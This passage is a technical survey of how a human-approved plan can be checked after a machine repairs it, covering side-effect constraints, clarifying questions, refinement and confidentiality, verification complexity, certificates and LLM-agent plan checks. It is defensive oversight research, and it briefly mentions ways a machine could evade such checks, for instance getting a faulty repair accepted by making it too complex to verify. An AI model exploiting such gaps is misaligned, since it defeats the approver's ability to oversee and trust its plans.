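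Both constraints forbid only new violations. If a file that should be private is already public, the program doesn't have to hide it. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can contradict itself. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter constraint, the avoid condition, which must be false throughout the plan. If an earlier job had left data with the storage firm, an avoid condition on dataAtFirm would rule out every plan, while dont-disturb would still allow the move. Steinmetz and colleagues also show how a planner can recognise states from which it can no longer avoid the condition, which would help a machine ask before entering one.

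When a new action threatens a dont-disturb constraint, Weld and Etzioni's planner has four options. Suppose the constraint is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner wants to delete a paper:

1. It can *disavow* the threat if the action's effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because the paper exists.
2. It can *confront* the threat if the harmful effect occurs only under some circumstances, by making sure they don't arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this doesn't apply either.
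3. It can *evade* the threat by making the constraint true in another way, in this case by copying the paper to tape first.
4. Otherwise, it must *refuse* to add the action and look for another plan.

Detecting a threat takes polynomial time. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, so the planner must refuse a command that it can carry out only by violating such a constraint.

With a restore constraint, by contrast, the planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds clean-up actions, abandoning any that prove impossible. Putting the goal first is questionable for a repair. The approver accepted the database move when it could be done tidily. If only untidy ways remain, her approval is weak evidence that she would accept the mess, so the machine should ask her.

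The two-phase procedure can also create a mess unnecessarily. Suppose method 2 had no deleteUpload and no other action could remove the upload. A planner that chose method 2 in the first phase would leave the data with the firm, even if a direct transfer would have left nothing to clean up. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this flaw but had not encountered it in practice, which they think is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

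deleteUpload satisfies the restore constraint but does not undo the disclosure, which is irreversible. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for unrequested changes in what people or machines know or believe. These side effects include revealing private information, creating false beliefs and leaving someone ignorant of something they used to know.

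In one simulation, a robot cooks a meal and puts both the utensils and the dishes into the nearest cupboard to save time. A person who expects the dishes in their old place needs seven extra actions to find them, and one who checks only one cupboard never finds them. Similarly, if a database machine stored the snapshot in an unusual folder, a technician who needed it in an emergency could lose time searching for it or never find it.

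A modeller can record a disclosure by adding a fact such as firmHasHadData, which upload makes true and no action makes false. The disclosure then appears in end(π) as a lasting change, so the test for swapping methods would detect it too.

### Side effects in planning

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change caused by a plan that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They distinguish three kinds:

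- A *fluent side effect* is a fact whose final value differs from its initial one although the goal didn't ask for this. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan ran but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent can no longer reach a goal in the particular way it intended, even if other ways remain.

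Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any way of reaching the goal that used to work.

To minimise fluent side effects, the researchers add a checking phase to the planning problem. After the plan reaches its goal, the planner must perform one bookkeeping action for every fact outside the goal. The action has a cost of 0 if the fact has its initial value and 1 if it doesn't, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects. They handle the other two kinds similarly, adding a cost for each goal or policy that the plan has blocked.

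In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, which animals then can't enter. It can clean up to three cells. There are three places that a beaver or a raccoon might want to reach:

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
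| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

The number of facts a plan changes is a poor measure of the harm it does. Changing fewer facts didn't help the animals. On a problem about painting floor tiles, it reduced the number of changed facts from six to two, but the plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

These definitions need two adjustments before a checker can apply them to the repair of an approved plan. The first is that the declared effects of the approved tasks should replace the goal. If the goal of the database move were the list *R* from the results reading, retiring the old server would count as a side effect, and a planner that minimised side effects would leave the server running.

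The second adjustment is to start the comparison from the initial state with the outside changes *F*⁺ and *F*⁻ already applied. Klassen and colleagues repeat a warning that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist changes made by others. This hardly matters in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent acts, but a repair responds to a change made by someone else. If the database machine had permission to edit the network rules, a penalty measured from the original state would encourage it to lift the administrator's block.

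Goal side effects also include harm to people who had no part in the approval. Suppose the storage firm limits how much the company may upload each month, and the finance team needs the rest of the allowance for its records. Method 2 uses up the allowance, and deleteUpload doesn't restore it. The fair baseline is what the finance team could have done after the original plan. Otherwise, the repair would also be blamed for blocking reports that only the old server could produce, even though the approver had already agreed to retire that server.

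### Asking which changes are acceptable

The approver will rarely have time to classify every possible change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide features into those the machine may change (*free*), those it may not (*locked*), and those whose status it doesn't know (*unknown*). The machine treats unknown features as locked until someone tells it otherwise, and it selects a few to ask about.

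Suppose the direct transfer is blocked and the machine has four other ways of copying the database:

| Route | Time | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Storage firm | 2 hours | dataAtFirm |
| The customers' own connection | 3 hours | siteSlow |
| Test server, over the same connection | 5 hours | siteSlow, testDataLost |
| Technician with a disk | 10 hours | none |

The machine first works out which features it should ask the approver about. If it may change every feature, the best route is through the storage firm, so dataAtFirm is relevant. If dataAtFirm is locked, the best route is the customers' connection, so siteSlow is relevant too. If both are locked, only the disk remains. The test server is never the best route, because the customers' connection is faster whenever siteSlow is free. The machine therefore doesn't need to ask about testDataLost.

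If the machine may ask about only one feature, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most time it could lose by not having asked a better question. If it asks about dataAtFirm, the worst case is that the answer is no and she would have allowed a slow site. The job then takes ten hours instead of three, a regret of seven. If it asks about siteSlow, the job takes ten hours instead of two in the worst case, a regret of eight, so it asks about dataAtFirm.

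Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 small grids, each with ten carpets that a robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. In every case they checked, it found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

They also consider *revertible* features, which the machine may change as long as it changes them back. This corresponds to a restore constraint and separates the question of whether the data may go to the firm from the question of whether it may stay there. The second is rarely worth asking, because deleting the upload takes little time.

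Without a technician with a disk, the machine would have no route known to be acceptable. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case with a method that asks as few questions as possible, on average, until it either finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that data is allowed to leave the company's computers, and a 0.6 probability for each of firms A and B that the machine is allowed to use it. Each route requires permission for the data to leave and permission to use one of the firms.

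Asking first whether data may leave at all takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes at once. Asking about a firm first takes 2.24, even though a yes is more likely. The probabilities and results come from an example in the paper that has the same structure.

Both papers assume that the person and the machine describe the world using the same features. An approver who doesn't know what "dataAtFirm" covers may give an answer that the machine misapplies.

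### What refinement preserves

Some safeguards carry over to a repair automatically. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the term *trace property* for a requirement that each execution of a system either meets or fails on its own. One of their examples is "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". If *S* is the set of executions that meet the requirement, then

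*L*(*N′*) ⊆ *L*(*N*) ⊆ *S* implies *L*(*N′*) ⊆ *S*.

If every execution of the approved plan obeys a ban, and the new plan allows only executions that the approved plan allowed, the new plan obeys the ban too. Every refinement of the database plan wipes the old server only after Switch, so no repair within the refinement space can wipe it earlier. A repair could still break a ban on dataAtFirm, because six of the approved refinements already do.

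Other requirements concern the set of executions as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider call these *hyperproperties*, and a refinement can break them. One example is a limit on average response time across all executions. If method 1 takes 30 minutes and method 2 takes 90, a plan that uses each equally often averages 60 minutes. A repaired plan that always uses method 2 averages 90, even though each of its executions was acceptable before the repair.

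Confidentiality works in the same way, because what an observer learns from one execution depends on which others were possible. Suppose the company is moving its database and wants to keep secret whether it has had a security breach. The approved plan lets the machine send the notice early or late, and the machine decides by tossing a coin. After a failure, it instead sends the notice early if there was a breach and late if there wasn't, so the timing reveals the secret.

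| Breach | Notice | Possible in the approved plan | Possible after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | early | yes | no |
| no | late | yes | yes |
| yes | early | yes | yes |
| yes | late | yes | no |

The approved plan already allowed both remaining executions, so the repair passes the inclusion test. But a customer who knows the rule can now tell from an early notice that there was a breach, which they could not do under the approved plan.

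This is the *refinement paradox*. In the version in *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007), "choose a visible value" can become "set the visible value to the secret", because ordinary refinement lets the implementer settle an open choice in any way. The secret may also lose its randomness, since ordinary refinement allows a secret with only one possible value to replace a secret with two (Morgan, 2009). A machine that should pick a random key to encrypt an upload could then use the same key every time and still pass as a valid refinement.

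Morgan solves this by tracking the secret values an observer still considers possible and accepting a refinement only if it doesn't shrink this set. After an early notice, the set is {breach, no breach} under the approved plan but {breach} under the repaired plan, so the repair fails this test.

The method assumes that the observer knows the program, sees which steps it takes and remembers every visible value. A program that copies a secret into a visible variable has therefore revealed the secret, even if it then overwrites the variable with 0. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends the solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with several actors and their policies.

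Another solution is to require a property that refinement can't break. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves a class of hyperproperties that includes all those they classify as safety requirements. One that is useful for approval is *observational determinism*, which requires any two executions that look the same to an outsider at the start to look the same throughout. Removing executions can't break this, because every remaining pair already met the requirement. For the database move, the approver could require the machine to send the notice at a fixed time that doesn't depend on the breach. The coin toss wouldn't meet this stricter requirement, even though it keeps the secret.

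### Effects missing from the model

The main objection to all these tests is that they cover only the effects somebody has modelled. For example, the database model has no fact for the country where the storage firm keeps its servers, so a repair could send the data abroad without changing the profile. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider incomplete models inevitable, and in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* they extend this view to machine-learned models. Klassen and colleagues likewise concede that a planner can't protect a vase if its model doesn't represent whether the vase is broken.

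They expect models learned from data to include more effects than handwritten ones, which often have no symbols for side effects. This would make the tests more useful but also give the approver many more changes to classify.

Limits on resources and permissions give some protection against effects that nobody listed. If the machine may not send any data outside the company, method 2 is impossible, even if the person who set the limit had never heard of the storage firm. Behnke and colleagues note that a planner can avoid an action by removing it from the model, though no algorithm can always determine whether a plan still exists without it. For resources that a plan must use, Weld and Etzioni suggest an instruction to consume as little as possible, but finding the plan that consumes the least may require examining every plan. A fixed limit is easier to check but cruder, since permission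 to upload 50 gigabytes doesn't specify which data may be uploaded.

A conservative default helps only with unclassified features that are in the model. To guard against side effects on features missing from the model, the machine would also have to avoid any action whose effects nobody has fully described. That would exclude many useful actions and force the machine to stop more often.

Depending on how the machine words its question, a person may notice side effects that its model leaves out. "May dataAtFirm become true?" is about one fact. "May I send the customer database to this storage firm for about an hour?" describes the action itself, so she may remember that the firm's servers are abroad or that its contract has expired. She can't think of everything, and Zhang and colleagues rule out asking about every feature because it would be unbearably tedious. The machine should save such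 questions for actions that send something out of the company, spend money or can't be undone, where an effect missing from the model is likely to do the most harm.

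## Which tests an algorithm can decide, and at what cost

A program can judge repairs by answering one of three questions. The *verification* question is whether a finished repair, together with the actions already executed, is a refinement of the approved plan. The *existence* question is whether there is any such repair. The *inclusion* question is whether every refinement of a new abstract plan is also a refinement of the approved one.

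These questions differ greatly in difficulty. An NP-complete problem has answers that are quick to check but can be very slow to find. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm always stops when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

Two properties of the method library matter most. A library is *acyclic* if no task can reappear beneath itself in a decomposition tree. It is *totally ordered* if every method puts its steps in one fixed sequence, and here the approved plan must do the same. For libraries without variables, the answers are:

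| Library | Verification | Existence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | NP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Acyclic | NP-complete | decidable | decidable |
| Totally ordered | polynomial | decidable | undecidable |
| Acyclic and totally ordered | polynomial | decidable | decidable |

### Why verification is hard

In 2015, Behnke and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem into a question about a plan. The known problem, called vertex cover, asks whether a limited number of guards standing at crossings can watch every street in a town. Suppose a town has three crossings, *a*, *b* and *c*, with one street between *a* and *b* and another between *b* and *c*, and there is one guard. The plan to verify names each crossing as many times as there are streets:

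*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *c*, *c*.

The approved plan contains four tasks in no particular order:

- one task for each street, which becomes the crossing at either end of that street;
- one task for each of the two crossings without a guard, which becomes two copies of any one crossing.

The tasks for the unguarded crossings use up both copies of two crossings. The two street tasks then have to share the third crossing, which works only if both streets end there. Both streets end at crossing *b*, so the plan is a refinement. With more guards, extra tasks use up the leftover copies. A fast verifier would therefore solve the guard problem quickly for any town.

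The actions in this proof have no preconditions or effects, the methods contain no order constraints, and nothing is recursive. The difficulty comes entirely from working out which action belongs to which task.

Lin, Olz and colleagues point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that verification can be hard even without abstract tasks. Brand and colleagues prove that it is still NP-complete when the approved plan consists of separate chains of steps and uses only two kinds of action. Suppose several workers each follow a fixed list of reads and writes, while a shared log records only "read" or "write". Checking whether the log could have come from those lists is hard because an entry might belong to any of several workers. If the log also names the worker, a checker only has to compare each worker's entries with the right list.

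The problem is easier if there are few chains. Brand and colleagues' algorithm goes through the log and tracks how far each chain could have got. Three chains of 20 steps have 21³ = 9,261 combinations of positions, while ten have about 17 trillion. Steps without any order constraints don't count as chains.

To handle abstract tasks as well, the algorithm can first list every way to decompose them. If the approved plan has *c* abstract tasks, each task has at most *m* methods, each method has at most *s* steps, and the tree is at most *d* levels deep, the number of resulting networks is at most

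*m*^(*c*(1 + *s* + … + *s*^(*d*−1))).

For the database move, this gives a limit of 2³ = 8. The true number is two, because only Copy has a choice of methods. With the same numbers but three levels, the limit is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

### Parsing a totally ordered plan

In a totally ordered library, all the actions that come from one abstract task are consecutive in the finished plan. This makes the library equivalent to a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Höller, Behnke and colleagues proved in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* that totally ordered HTN problems generate exactly the context-free languages, the sets of sequences that such grammars generate. Verifying a plan is then the same as parsing a sentence, which takes polynomial time.

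A standard parsing algorithm called CYK works upwards from the individual actions. Lin, Behnke and colleagues, in *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, adapted it to plans. To see how it works, take a smaller version of the database move in which the task Move consists of Copy, Switch and Retire, in that order. The algorithm first splits longer methods with helper tasks, so that none has more than two steps:

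- Move becomes Copy, Rest.
- Rest becomes Switch, Retire.
- Copy becomes openLink, Send, and Send becomes transfer, closeLink.
- Copy can also become upload, Fetch, and Fetch becomes download, deleteUpload.
- Retire becomes wipe, powerOff.

Let *A*[*i*, *j*] be the set of tasks that can produce exactly the actions from position *i* to position *j*. For a single position, the set contains the action itself (and any task that can become that action alone). For a longer stretch, the algorithm tries every place to split it:

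*A*[*i*, *j*] = {*c* : a method turns *c* into *x*, *y*, with *x* ∈ *A*[*i*, *k*] and *y* ∈ *A*[*k*+1, *j*] for some *i* ≤ *k* < *j*}.

For the plan openLink, transfer, closeLink, Switch, wipe, powerOff, the completed table is:

| Start \ End | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | openLink | – | Copy | – | – | Move |
| 2 | | transfer | Send | – | – | – |
| 3 | | | closeLink | – | – | – |
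| 4 | | | | Switch | – | Rest |
| 5 | | | | | wipe | Retire |
| 6 | | | | | | powerOff |

Move appears in the top right corner, so the methods can generate the whole plan. Suppose the machine abandons the direct transfer after opening the link, and the record becomes openLink, upload, download, deleteUpload, Switch, wipe, powerOff. The algorithm finds Move for positions 2 to 7 but nothing for positions 1 to 7, so the plan fails. The table shows that the first action is the one that doesn't fit.

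The algorithm must also test method preconditions. If the method for Retire requires that no court has ordered the company to preserve the old server, the algorithm checks this condition in the state before wipe and enters Retire only if it holds.

A plan with *n* actions has (*n*³ − *n*)/6 combinations of a stretch and a split, which is 35 for the six actions above and about 167 million for a thousand actions. At each split, the algorithm may have to consider many methods, so its worst-case running time is proportional to the number of methods times *n*³.

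The full database plan is not totally ordered, because Notify can occur between the actions of Copy. A checker can still remove Notify, parse the other eight actions, and separately confirm that Notify comes before Switch.

### How long verifiers take in practice

One way to check plans that are not totally ordered is to translate the question into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Behnke, Höller and Biundo built the first HTN plan verifier this way in *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)*. The formula describes a decomposition tree layer by layer, with the approved tasks at the top and the finished plan at the bottom. Any values that satisfy it describe a valid tree. If there are none, no valid tree with that number of layers exists.

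The formula needs enough layers for a negative answer to be reliable, but not so many that it becomes unmanageable. For the largest test domain, a general mathematical bound set the limit at 11,032 layers. Following the longest chain of tasks in the library lowered that limit to eight.

They tested the verifier on solutions to 101 planning problems. They also tested it on random sequences of executable actions and on solutions in which they had replaced one action with another:

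| Plans | Longest solving time |
|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | under 451 seconds |
| Random sequences that are not solutions | under 120 seconds |
| Solutions with one action replaced | 1,123 seconds |

A faulty repair is likely to resemble the plans in the last row, since most of it comes from a plan that was correct.

The adapted CYK algorithm had a larger test, with 12,367 totally ordered plans from the 2020 International Planning Competition and a limit of ten minutes for each. The researchers ran the test twice, once with the original method preconditions and once without them. The figures below are the percentages of plans that each verifier decided in time:

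| Verifier | Valid, with preconditions | Invalid, with preconditions | Valid, without | Invalid, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYK | 99.6 | 100 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| Translation into a planning problem | 99.7 | 97.0 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Earlier parser | 83.6 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 86.1 |
| SAT | not supported | not supported | 9.2 | 64.3 |

Removing the preconditions made 343 of the 1,406 invalid plans valid, so a checker that ignored method preconditions would have passed almost a quarter of the invalid plans. The results also show that a polynomial algorithm can run out of time, so even a checker for totally ordered plans needs a way to report that it has no answer.

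### Libraries with variables

Modellers usually write one method for copy(*d*, *x*, *y*), where *d* is any database and *x* and *y* are any two servers, rather than a separate method for every server. With 20 possible values for each variable, a method with three variables stands for 8,000 separate methods, and one with ten variables stands for about ten trillion.

Verification is much harder for such libraries. Lin, Olz and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) gives the exact complexity. If some methods can replace a task with nothing, verification is EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. If no method can do this, it is PSPACE-complete. Putting all steps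 in a fixed order makes verification polynomial for libraries without variables, but it doesn't help here.

The proofs use the values in a task's name as a computer's memory. A task such as State(1, 0, 1) becomes State(0, 0, 1), then another State task, for exponentially many steps. None of these steps adds an action to the plan, so a plan with at most one action can depend on an enormous tree that the plan doesn't show.

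If each task, method and action has only a few variables, a program can write out all their versions in polynomial time and use an ordinary verifier. For an approval, several methods with two or three variables are therefore better than one general method with ten. It is also worth checking whether methods that do nothing are needed. Lauer and colleagues found none in 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones in the 2023 planning competition, so modellers can often do without them.

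### Whether any acceptable repair exists

No algorithm can always determine whether a machine should keep searching for a repair after a failure or stop and ask. If nothing has been executed yet, the question is whether the approved tasks have any executable refinement. Suppose one task generates the sentences of one context-free grammar and another generates those of a second grammar. Preconditions can force the two tasks to take turns and produce the same letters. A plan then exists only if the grammars have a sentence in common, and no algorithm can determine this for every pair of grammars.

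The problem is semi-decidable, because a program can check longer and longer refinements until it finds a repair. If no repair exists, the search may never end, and the database move may remain half finished.

An acyclic library rules this out because it has only finitely many refinements. Both the number of refinements and the plans themselves can still be huge. If each task becomes two tasks on the next level, 30 levels produce a plan with more than a billion actions. For the database move, a program only has to go through 12 sequences.

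A total order also makes existence decidable, even if the library is recursive. A *finite automaton*, which is like a flow chart with a fixed number of positions and no counters, can check whether a sequence of actions can run. It needs one position for each possible state of the world, and the 11 facts in the database model give 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. With some extra positions, it can also require the sequence to begin with the executed prefix and apply the administrator's change at the right moment. An algorithm can always determine whether the library's context-free grammar generates at least one sequence that the automaton accepts. But each additional fact doubles the number of states, so this can take very long for a detailed model.

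If the repaired plan may have at most *k* actions, a program can decide the test for any library without variables by trying every sequence up to that length and verifying each one. According to Lin and colleagues, this problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against *k* itself, and NEXPTIME-complete, like the earlier problem with a budget of edits, if we measure it against the number of digits in *k*. A limit of 20 actions would suit the database move. A failed search shows only that no repair is that short, but this is a good enough reason to ask the approver.

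### Comparing two abstract plans

Inclusion is undecidable even if the library is totally ordered and its actions have no preconditions. This follows from Höller and colleagues' result, because any two context-free grammars can serve as the methods for two abstract plans. An algorithm for inclusion could therefore determine whether every sentence of one grammar is also a sentence of the other, and a standard result in computer science is that no algorithm can do this for every pair of grammars.

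The usual proof represents each run of a computer program as a sequence of symbols. A context-free grammar can generate every sequence that is *not* a correct record of a completed run, because a single error makes a record incorrect and the grammar's rules can produce every kind of error. If these sequences are the refinements of the approved plan and the new plan allows all sequences, then the new plan stays within the approved one only if the program never finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

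Search can disprove inclusion, whereas it can prove existence. A program can list the new plan's refinements and check each one against the approved plan. If one fails, the new plan is not included in the approved plan. If the new plan has infinitely many refinements, checking them one by one can never prove inclusion, because a later one might still fail. A proof then requires another method, such as deriving the new plan from the approved one.

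Inclusion becomes decidable if the approved refinements form a finite or *regular* set, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise them, and the new plan is totally ordered. The method has three steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the approved sequences.
2. Reverse its answers, so that it accepts everything outside the approved set.
3. Check whether the new plan has any refinement that the reversed automaton accepts. If it doesn't, the new plan is inside.

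(If the automaton allows several next positions for the same action, the program must first rewrite it so that each action leads to only one. This can make it exponentially larger.)

A regular set can be infinite. Suppose the library has a retry method that turns Copy into openLink, closeLink, Copy. The machine can then open and close the link any number of times before it copies the data. An automaton can recognise these sequences because it only has to track whether the link is open, not the number of attempts. The sequences in the city-centre toll example don't form a regular set, because a driver must make as many payments as there were stretches of road, and an automaton with a fixed number of states can't count without limit.

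This suggests how to write an approval that a program can compare with later plans. In a totally ordered library, a task that can lead back to itself should do so only as the last step of a method, as in the retry example. If numbers have to match, the approver can set a maximum, such as ten stretches of toll road. If the approved plan leaves some steps unordered, an automaton is usually more compact than a list of the allowed sequences. Ten actions in no fixed order have 3,628,800 sequences, but an automaton needs only 1,024 positions to track which actions have run.

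An approval can be easy to compare and still be unsafe. Höller and colleagues proved that the refinements always form a regular set if the planner may insert any action, but an approval that permits this would also allow the needless upload to the storage firm.

A checker can often avoid the inclusion question. If the machine works out all the details of the new plan before it continues, the checker can verify the finished repair. It has to test inclusion only if the machine will start before settling the later steps.

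### Certificates

The machine can submit the decomposition tree with the repair as a *certificate*, so that the checker only has to confirm that the tree is correct rather than search for one. This usually takes little extra computation, because an HTN planner already builds such a tree while it plans.

Besides the tree, a certificate must link each leaf to a particular action in the complete record. Behnke and colleagues proved that matching a plan to a given set of decompositions is still NP-complete, because several steps may have the same name and the checker would have to work out which is which. If the repair leaves some steps unordered, the certificate must also give an order in which they can run, since finding one can be just as hard.

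Consider the repair for the case in which the administrator blocked large transfers before the machine opened the link:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, upload, download, deleteUpload, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

The checker has to confirm the following:

| Check | Number |
|---|---|
| The tasks at the top of the tree are the five approved ones | 5 |
| Each method was in the library and produces exactly the steps beneath it | 3 |
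| Each leaf matches a different action in the record | 9 |
| Each pair of actions with a required order appears in that order | 31 |
| Each precondition holds when its action starts | 9 |
| The record begins with the actions that have already run | 2 |

This makes 59 simple checks. Most concern the order, and their number grows at most with the square of the plan's length. The tree stays small if the library has no variables. Behnke and colleagues give a limit of 2*n*(|*C*| + 1) decompositions for a plan with *n* actions and a set *C* of abstract tasks. For the database move, with one extra task for the whole job, this is 2 · 9 · 5 = 90, although the actual tree has only four. If the library has variables, the tree can be exponentially large, and then a certificate no longer makes checking fast.

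The checker doesn't have to trust the machine that wrote the certificate, because a false tree fails one of the checks. But it needs its own copy of the method library from the time of the approval, and it should take the executed actions from the execution log. Otherwise, the machine could add a method that makes the repaired plan pass, or leave out an action that would make it fail.

A valid certificate proves that the methods allow the plan, but not that the methods achieve their intended effects. *ChatHTN* (2025) addresses this with the verifier tasks described earlier, which the planner adds whether a method comes from a language model or a human modeller. In the database move, these tasks would add four checks: that the snapshot is verified after BackUp, that the data is on the new server after Copy, and that the old server has no data and no power after Retire.

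### A staged test

A checker can combine these methods by starting with cheap tests and running a costly one only if it still has no answer. In the following procedure, "log" means the executed actions together with any outside changes, and "rest" means the actions still to come:

```
judge(approval, log, rest, certificate, time_limit):

    plan = executed actions in log, followed by rest

    if plan contains an action no approved task can produce:
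        return OUTSIDE
    if plan cannot run, given the outside changes in log:
        return OUTSIDE
    if plan violates the approver's lists of facts:
        return OUTSIDE

    if certificate passes every check:
        return INSIDE

    if approval includes a complete list or automaton:
        if it accepts plan: return INSIDE
        else: return OUTSIDE

    start the clock
    if approved plan and library are totally ordered:
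        run the CYK algorithm
    else:
        run a general verifier

    if it finishes within time_limit:
        return its answer
    return UNKNOWN
```

The first test rejects the repair in which a technician carries the data on a disk, because no approved method contains writeDisk. The third test rejects the upload if the approver has listed dataAtFirm as a forbidden fact. If she hasn't, the repair with 59 checks passes because of its certificate.

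The repair that opens the link and then switches to the storage firm fails at a later check. All its actions are in the library, and the whole record can run, but no valid tree contains both openLink and upload, so the machine can't supply a certificate. If the approval includes the 12 refinements, the checker compares the record with them and returns OUTSIDE. Otherwise, a verifier reaches the same answer by searching.

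A failed certificate doesn't prove that a repair falls outside the approved plan, since a different tree might work. The procedure therefore continues instead of rejecting the plan. If the approver has allowed certain clean-up actions, the certificate should also mark which actions the machine inserted under that permission. The checker can then set them aside before it examines the tree, without guessing whether a closeLink belongs to a method or to the clean-up.

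### When the checker runs out of time

An unfinished search is weak evidence that a repair is acceptable, even if the checker has found nothing wrong within the time limit. In the SAT experiment, every genuine solution took less than 451 seconds, while some of the plans with one wrong action took longer. With a limit of 500 seconds, every plan left undecided would have been faulty.

The CYK experiment had the opposite result. With method preconditions, the algorithm decided every invalid plan in time, and all 44 undecided plans were valid. So a timeout may point to a good repair with one verifier and a bad one with another. If a checker treated UNKNOWN as INSIDE, a machine could also get a faulty repair accepted by making it too complicated to check.

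Stopping on UNKNOWN causes false alarms. In the CYK experiment, it would have done so for 44 of 10,961 valid plans, or about 0.4 per cent. Without method preconditions, the figure would have been 12 per cent. An approver who gets that many needless questions may start approving without reading them, and the check would then offer little protection.

As with any stop partway through a job, the machine should carry out any approved clean-up before it waits. It can ask fewer questions by choosing a different repair that it can supply a certificate for, or by giving the checker more time if the job isn't urgent.

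If the machine has to ask the approver, it should tell her whether the answer was OUTSIDE or UNKNOWN. OUTSIDE means the repair needs a new approval, and the machine can often show her which step doesn't fit. UNKNOWN means the old approval may already cover the repair, so she can either approve the repair anyway or have an engineer look for a valid tree.

### What a proof assumes about the world

Every answer from the checker depends on the model. Lin, Behnke and colleagues mention that modellers can find mistakes in a model by running a verifier on a plan that ought to be valid. If the plan fails, something is wrong with the model. An OUTSIDE answer can also result from a mistake in the model. If every engineer agrees that the machine should close the link after a failed transfer, but the checker rejects the record, the library probably lacks a method for this.

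An INSIDE answer can also be wrong, for example because the log is out of date. Suppose somebody at the storage firm deletes the upload before the machine downloads it. The certificate showed that dataAtFirm would be true when download starts, but the deletion makes it false. The machine can catch this by testing each action's preconditions again just before the action, using the actual state of the servers. The seven remaining actions of the repair have only seven preconditions in total.

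Testing again doesn't help if the model describes an action incorrectly. In the model, deleteUpload makes dataAtFirm false. But if the firm backs up its storage every night, a copy may survive the deletion, and the machine will still record that the data is gone. All 59 checks and a comparison of the end states would pass. The approver can learn of this only from someone who knows how the firm handles its backups.

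## What is checked when language-model agents depart from a plan

The tests described so far need a method library and a list of effects for each action. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. It might show the approver a five-sentence plan, with steps such as "Back up the customer database" and "Copy it to the new server", and then carry it out by calling *tools*, which are programs such as a command line or an email service. Nothing records which tool calls count as copying, so it has no meaning to say that one plan refines another until somebody supplies a substitute for the method library and the lists of effects.

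*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual loop for language-model agents, in which a model reviews the original plan and the situation so far, then continues, writes a completely new plan or marks the task as finished. The guide also recommends human review, but the loop itself doesn't check whether a new plan is still the one a person accepted.

Other designs do check something, by fixing the plan as a program with typed steps, enforcing rules about tool calls, or prompting another model for an assessment.

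### Fixing the plan as a program

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, present a design for assistants that use apps from many developers. It works in four stages:

1. A language model reads only the user's request. It invents *abstract apps*, each with a name, a description and the types of its inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that calls them. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
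2. The system matches each abstract app to an installed one. It first discards apps whose descriptions are too dissimilar, and then a second model judges each remaining pair separately. If the inputs or outputs don't line up, this model also supplies an adapter.
3. Before anything runs, a static check follows the data through the program.
4. The program runs with each app in its own container. Whatever an app returns is treated as plain data and never enters a model's prompt, so it can't change the plan.

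For the database move, the first stage might produce this program:

```
def main():
    BackUp(database="customers")
    Copy(database="customers", source="old", target="new")
    Notify(group="customers")
    Switch(target="new")
    Retire(server="old")
```

The static check needs a sensitivity label for each source of data and a clearance for each app. If the customer data is labeled internal and the storage firm's app has clearance only for public data, the system rejects any match that sends the data to that app. Among permitted matches, it prefers one that needs fewer privileges. If no match is permitted, it stops with an error message.

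Li and colleagues call the abstract plan a "hard constraint" on what the system can do, which is true of the order of the calls and the data that passes between them. What happens inside a call also depends on whether the second model matches the right app. Types are little help here, because an app that copies the old database to the new server can have the same input and output types as one that copies it in the wrong direction. The labels have to be complete, since the check can't detect a leak of data that the user forgot to label. The containers also have to keep apps isolated, and the design doesn't cover apps that break out.

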